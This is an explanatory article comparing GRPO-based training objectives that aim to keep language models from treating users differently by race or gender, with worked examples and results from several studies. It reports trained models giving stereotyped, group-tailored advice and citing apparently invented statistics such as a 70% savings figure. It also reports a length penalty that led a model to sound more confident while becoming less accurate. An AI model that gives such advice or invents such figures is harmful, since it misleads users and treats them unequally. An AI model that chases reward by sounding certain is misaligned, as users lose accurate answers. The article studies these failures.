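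$$r_i^{\text{exp}} = \hat{A}_i - \alpha\,(\bar{r}_{-i} - \bar{r}')(r_i - \bar{r}_{-i})$$

Here $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average score of the other answers in the same group, $\bar{r}'$ is the average score of the other group, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. For answers to $x'$, the formula swaps the two groups. The formula leaves out an answer's own score because including it in the estimated gap would bias the update.

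Suppose the answers to $x$ score 4, 5 and 9, the answers to $x'$ score 3, 4 and 5, and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

1. For the answer that scores 9, the other two average 4.5. That is 0.5 above the other group's average of 4, and the answer itself is 4.5 above the other two. It loses $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 4.5 = 0.225$.
2. For the answer that scores 4, the other two average 7. That is 3 above the other group's average, and the answer is 3 below the other two. Its correction is $-0.1 \times 3 \times (-3)$, a gain of 0.9.

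| Prompt | Score | Ordinary GRPO | Correction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x$ | 4 | −0.93 | +0.900 | −0.03 |
| $x$ | 5 | −0.46 | +0.375 | −0.09 |
| $x$ | 9 | +1.39 | −0.225 | +1.16 |
| $x'$ | 3 | −1.22 | −0.225 | −1.45 |
| $x'$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x'$ | 5 | +1.22 | +0.375 | +1.60 |

The best answer to each prompt still has the highest total, so training still rewards quality. But the correction favors weak answers in the higher-scoring group, so it can narrow the gap partly by making that group's answers worse. The gain of 0.9 is much larger than the loss of 0.225 because one high score creates most of the gap in this small group. In the experiments, each group had 16 answers, so leaving one out would usually change the average far less.

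The more serious problem is that $\mu$ and $\mu'$ come from different prompts, whose scores may not be on the same scale. If the model gives W to white users and B to Black users, the two bonuses cancel, and the remaining gap of $5.33 - 5.09 = 0.24$ is just Skywork's constant advantage for white prompts. In this example, the objective would push the model to close a gap that the answers didn't cause, and it wouldn't detect the difference between W and B.

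Transformed reward expectation matching avoids this by scoring both groups of answers under the same prompt. Let $\nu$ be the average score under $x$ of the answers to $x'$, after $\tau$ has rewritten them to fit $x$. Let $\nu'$ be the average score under $x'$ of the rewritten answers to $x$. The aim is to minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \nu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu' - \nu')^2$$

The gap is now $5.33 - 5.24 = 0.09$ under the white prompt and $5.09 - 5.00 = 0.09$ under the Black one. The constant no longer affects the gap, which now reflects only the preference for tailored answers.

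Even this objective can miss a difference in content. If the model recommended nursing to women and engineering to men, and the reward model scored both equally under both prompts, both gaps would be zero. An earlier method has a similar weakness. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) used GRPO to make a small Llama model's answers to men and women contain similar amounts of information. It reports less variation, but two very different lists of jobs can contain the same amount of information.

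### The experiment

Demir and colleagues built 2,582 matched pairs of prompts, 1,636 for race and 946 for gender, mostly from health questions and everyday requests to chatbots. The language model Kimi K2.5 wrote both prompts in each pair, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labeled the pairs according to the researchers' rules.

| Label | Pairs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers should match | 1,737 | Cooking instructions |
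| Answers should differ | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Either is acceptable | 466 | Advice before a blind date |

They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never refer to a person. The resulting model treated the groups alike but was not very helpful. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on the pairs whose answers should match, once with ordinary GRPO and once with each of the four objectives. They repeated this four times, holding out a different quarter of the data for testing each time.

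They tested forced choices with DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions and the Difference Awareness questions that call for equal treatment. They measured helpfulness by Skywork's scores on 725 prompts that mention nobody. Three language models rated whether each open-ended answer would give the other group the same advice, assume the same abilities, keep the same tone and avoid unrequested remarks about race or gender.

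The judges saw one answer at a time and had to imagine the swapped version. Their agreement was modest, with an average weighted kappa of 0.26 on pairs whose answers should match. All three gave the same rating 81% of the time, but most ratings were near the top of the scale, so they would often agree by chance. Averages over many answers are more reliable than any single rating.

### More helpful, less equal

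Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful and more biased. The resulting model had the largest gap on DiscrimEval, the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment, and the lowest ratings on all four criteria for open-ended answers. In one example, a user asked how to help a grandmother find a Medicare plan. When the grandmother was Black, the model called for "culturally competent" support and suggested searching for special programs for Black patients. It gave no such advice when the grandmother was white.

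This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that gender stereotypes became much rarer after reinforcement learning. The starting points may explain much of the difference. OpenAI compared models on tasks where earlier versions had already shown stereotypes, while Demir and colleagues deliberately started with a model that had little bias. The companies also used different reward models, so neither result shows what reinforcement learning does in general.

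All four new objectives slowed the growth of bias and reached about the same helpfulness as ordinary GRPO. None kept the model as invariant as it had been at the start, and the model trained with reward expectation matching ended with a far larger DiscrimEval gap than the starting model. The helpfulness test uses only prompts that don't mention people, so it can't show whether an objective narrowed a gap by making the favored group's answers worse.

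Response matching did well on forced choices but poorly on open-ended answers. On the savings question, the white user got a statement that race has no bearing on saving and a list of the usual steps. The Black user got many of the same steps, but also a list of Black-led organizations and a claim that Black people who save regularly reach their goals 70% faster. The next-token probabilities for this pair diverged by only 0.005 on average. However, a small difference at one point can insert a phrase about race that the rest of the answer then builds on, which can't happen in an answer as short as yes or no.

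Reward symmetrization reduced stereotypes, but the model sometimes added whole paragraphs about gender. When a woman asked about types of mortgage, it included a section of "considerations for women" and said that women often prefer fixed rates. The answer given to a man had nothing comparable. Demir and colleagues suspect that such remarks score well under both prompts. If so, averaging the two scores would not discourage them.

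Transformed reward expectation matching got the best ratings for open-ended answers, and its remaining failures were mostly unnecessary comments or disclaimers. The researchers tried three values of $\alpha$ for this objective. The largest, 0.2, narrowed the DiscrimEval gap further but made the model less helpful and lowered its ratings. They chose 0.1 partly because it gave the best ratings, so the comparison slightly favors this objective.

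Skywork also scored the answers written for each group against the swapped answers written for the other group, both under the first group's prompt. At the start of training, the two sets scored nearly the same. By the end, the difference was smaller with all four objectives than with ordinary GRPO, and smallest with reward symmetrization and the transformed objective. Even with the transformed objective, answers written for the group in the prompt scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher than the swapped answers across the four groups, so the model had still learned to tailor its answers.

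BBQ, a widely used bias test, would have missed most of this. Some of its multiple-choice questions give too little information to answer, and on these it checks whether a model picks the person who fits a stereotype instead of "unknown". By this measure, every trained model, including the one trained with ordinary GRPO, was less biased than the starting model, and the methods differed little.

### Training on pairs that should differ

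A developer would normally also train on prompts where race or gender matters. Demir and colleagues tried this with reward symmetrization and the transformed objective. They applied these methods only to pairs whose answers should match and used ordinary GRPO for everything else.

On pairs whose answers should differ, quality ratings fell when the researchers used ordinary GRPO throughout, but stayed close to the starting level with either new objective. Ratings were also higher with the new objectives on pairs where either kind of answer is acceptable. So training with the new objectives did not simply teach the model to ignore race and gender everywhere. However, the transformed objective made the model less accurate than ordinary GRPO did on the Difference Awareness questions that call for a distinction.

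In this more realistic setting, the new objectives still improved open-ended answers. They no longer had an advantage on yes-or-no decisions, where all three methods ended with the same DiscrimEval gap.

These results come from one small model and one reward model. The main DiscrimEval results cover only prompts that state race or gender explicitly. Since $\tau$ can't swap names, it is unclear how much the method would help when a name is the only clue to race or gender.

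### Scoring each answer separately

In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) also used GRPO to reduce bias, but without matched pairs. They trained a small reward model on 2,930 sentences that other language models had compared for bias. Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, then wrote four answers to each of 20,999 prompts, and GRPO made the least biased of the four more likely.

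The table compares this method with DPO and PPO. BOLD measures the toxicity of open-ended text, so lower scores are better. The BBQ row gives the share of unanswerable questions for which the model chose "unknown". TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Test | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BOLD | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0268 | 0.0140 |
| BBQ | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
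| TruthfulQA | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |

GRPO halved toxicity without reducing accuracy on TruthfulQA. The BBQ result is less impressive, because random guessing among the three options would score 33%. With eight answers per prompt instead of four, the score rose to 37.8%. Some of the reward model's training sentences came from BBQ, so BBQ is not a fully independent test. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, all three methods lowered the BBQ score.

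Scoring answers separately works for insults and open stereotypes, which a reader can recognize from a single answer. It can't detect that a model recommends better-paid jobs to men than to women if each list of jobs looks reasonable by itself.

### Constraining the reward model

Another approach is to correct the reward model before it trains anything. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add limits on how differently it may treat groups:

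$$\min_{\phi}\, \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathcal{L}(\phi) + \lambda^\top C(\phi)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss on human preferences, and $C$ measures how far the reward model exceeds each limit. The penalties $\lambda$ grow as long as the reward model exceeds the limits.

The version based on demographic parity requires the reward model to favor the answers people preferred with about the same average probability in every group. A version that Choi and colleagues call counterfactual fairness requires this among people who share some other attribute, such as age. Neither version compares the two prompts of a matched pair, so both are group tests. A reward model that scores answers W and B as in the example above could pass. If people preferred W for white users and B for Black users, it would favor the preferred answer by the same 0.09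 points in both groups, and GRPO would still teach the model to answer the two groups differently.

The researchers tested their reward models on BBQ by having them choose the answers. On unanswerable questions, the bias score was 14.73 for the language model Gemma-2 2B alone, 6.81 for a reward model built on Gemma with demographic parity, and 10.55 for one with their version of counterfactual fairness. Accuracy changed by about one point at most. The main BBQ comparison does not include a reward model trained without these fairness constraints, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training.

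Choi and colleagues also prove that a language model trained with the constrained reward model will be at least as fair as one trained with an ordinary reward model, apart from a small error. Their main tests do not check this directly, because they used the reward model only to choose between given answers or to pick the best of ten written by a language model.

### When one bias replaces another

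Correcting a reward for one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by correcting for length, since reward models often favor long answers. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and subtracted points for every token.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
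| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate, though accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. GRPO without the penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues explain that training still pushes the model toward high scores, so if length no longer helps, the model relies more on something else the reward model scores highly, such as sounding certain.

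The researchers prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule this out. The same corrected reward can improve one language model and harm another, depending on how each behaved before training, while every score on the fixed set stays the same. A developer therefore has to train a model with the corrected reward and examine the answers it then produces, including features the correction did not target. The researchers reviewed 30 published studies of such corrections, and none reported enough to show that a bias had gone away without another taking its place.

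Their experiments did not involve race or gender, but reward symmetrization may have had a similar effect when it reduced stereotypes and increased commentary about gender. Demir and colleagues could notice this because they examined the trained models' answers on several criteria. Those criteria did not include factual accuracy, although many of the sample answers cite statistics that look invented, such as the 70% figure for Black savers.
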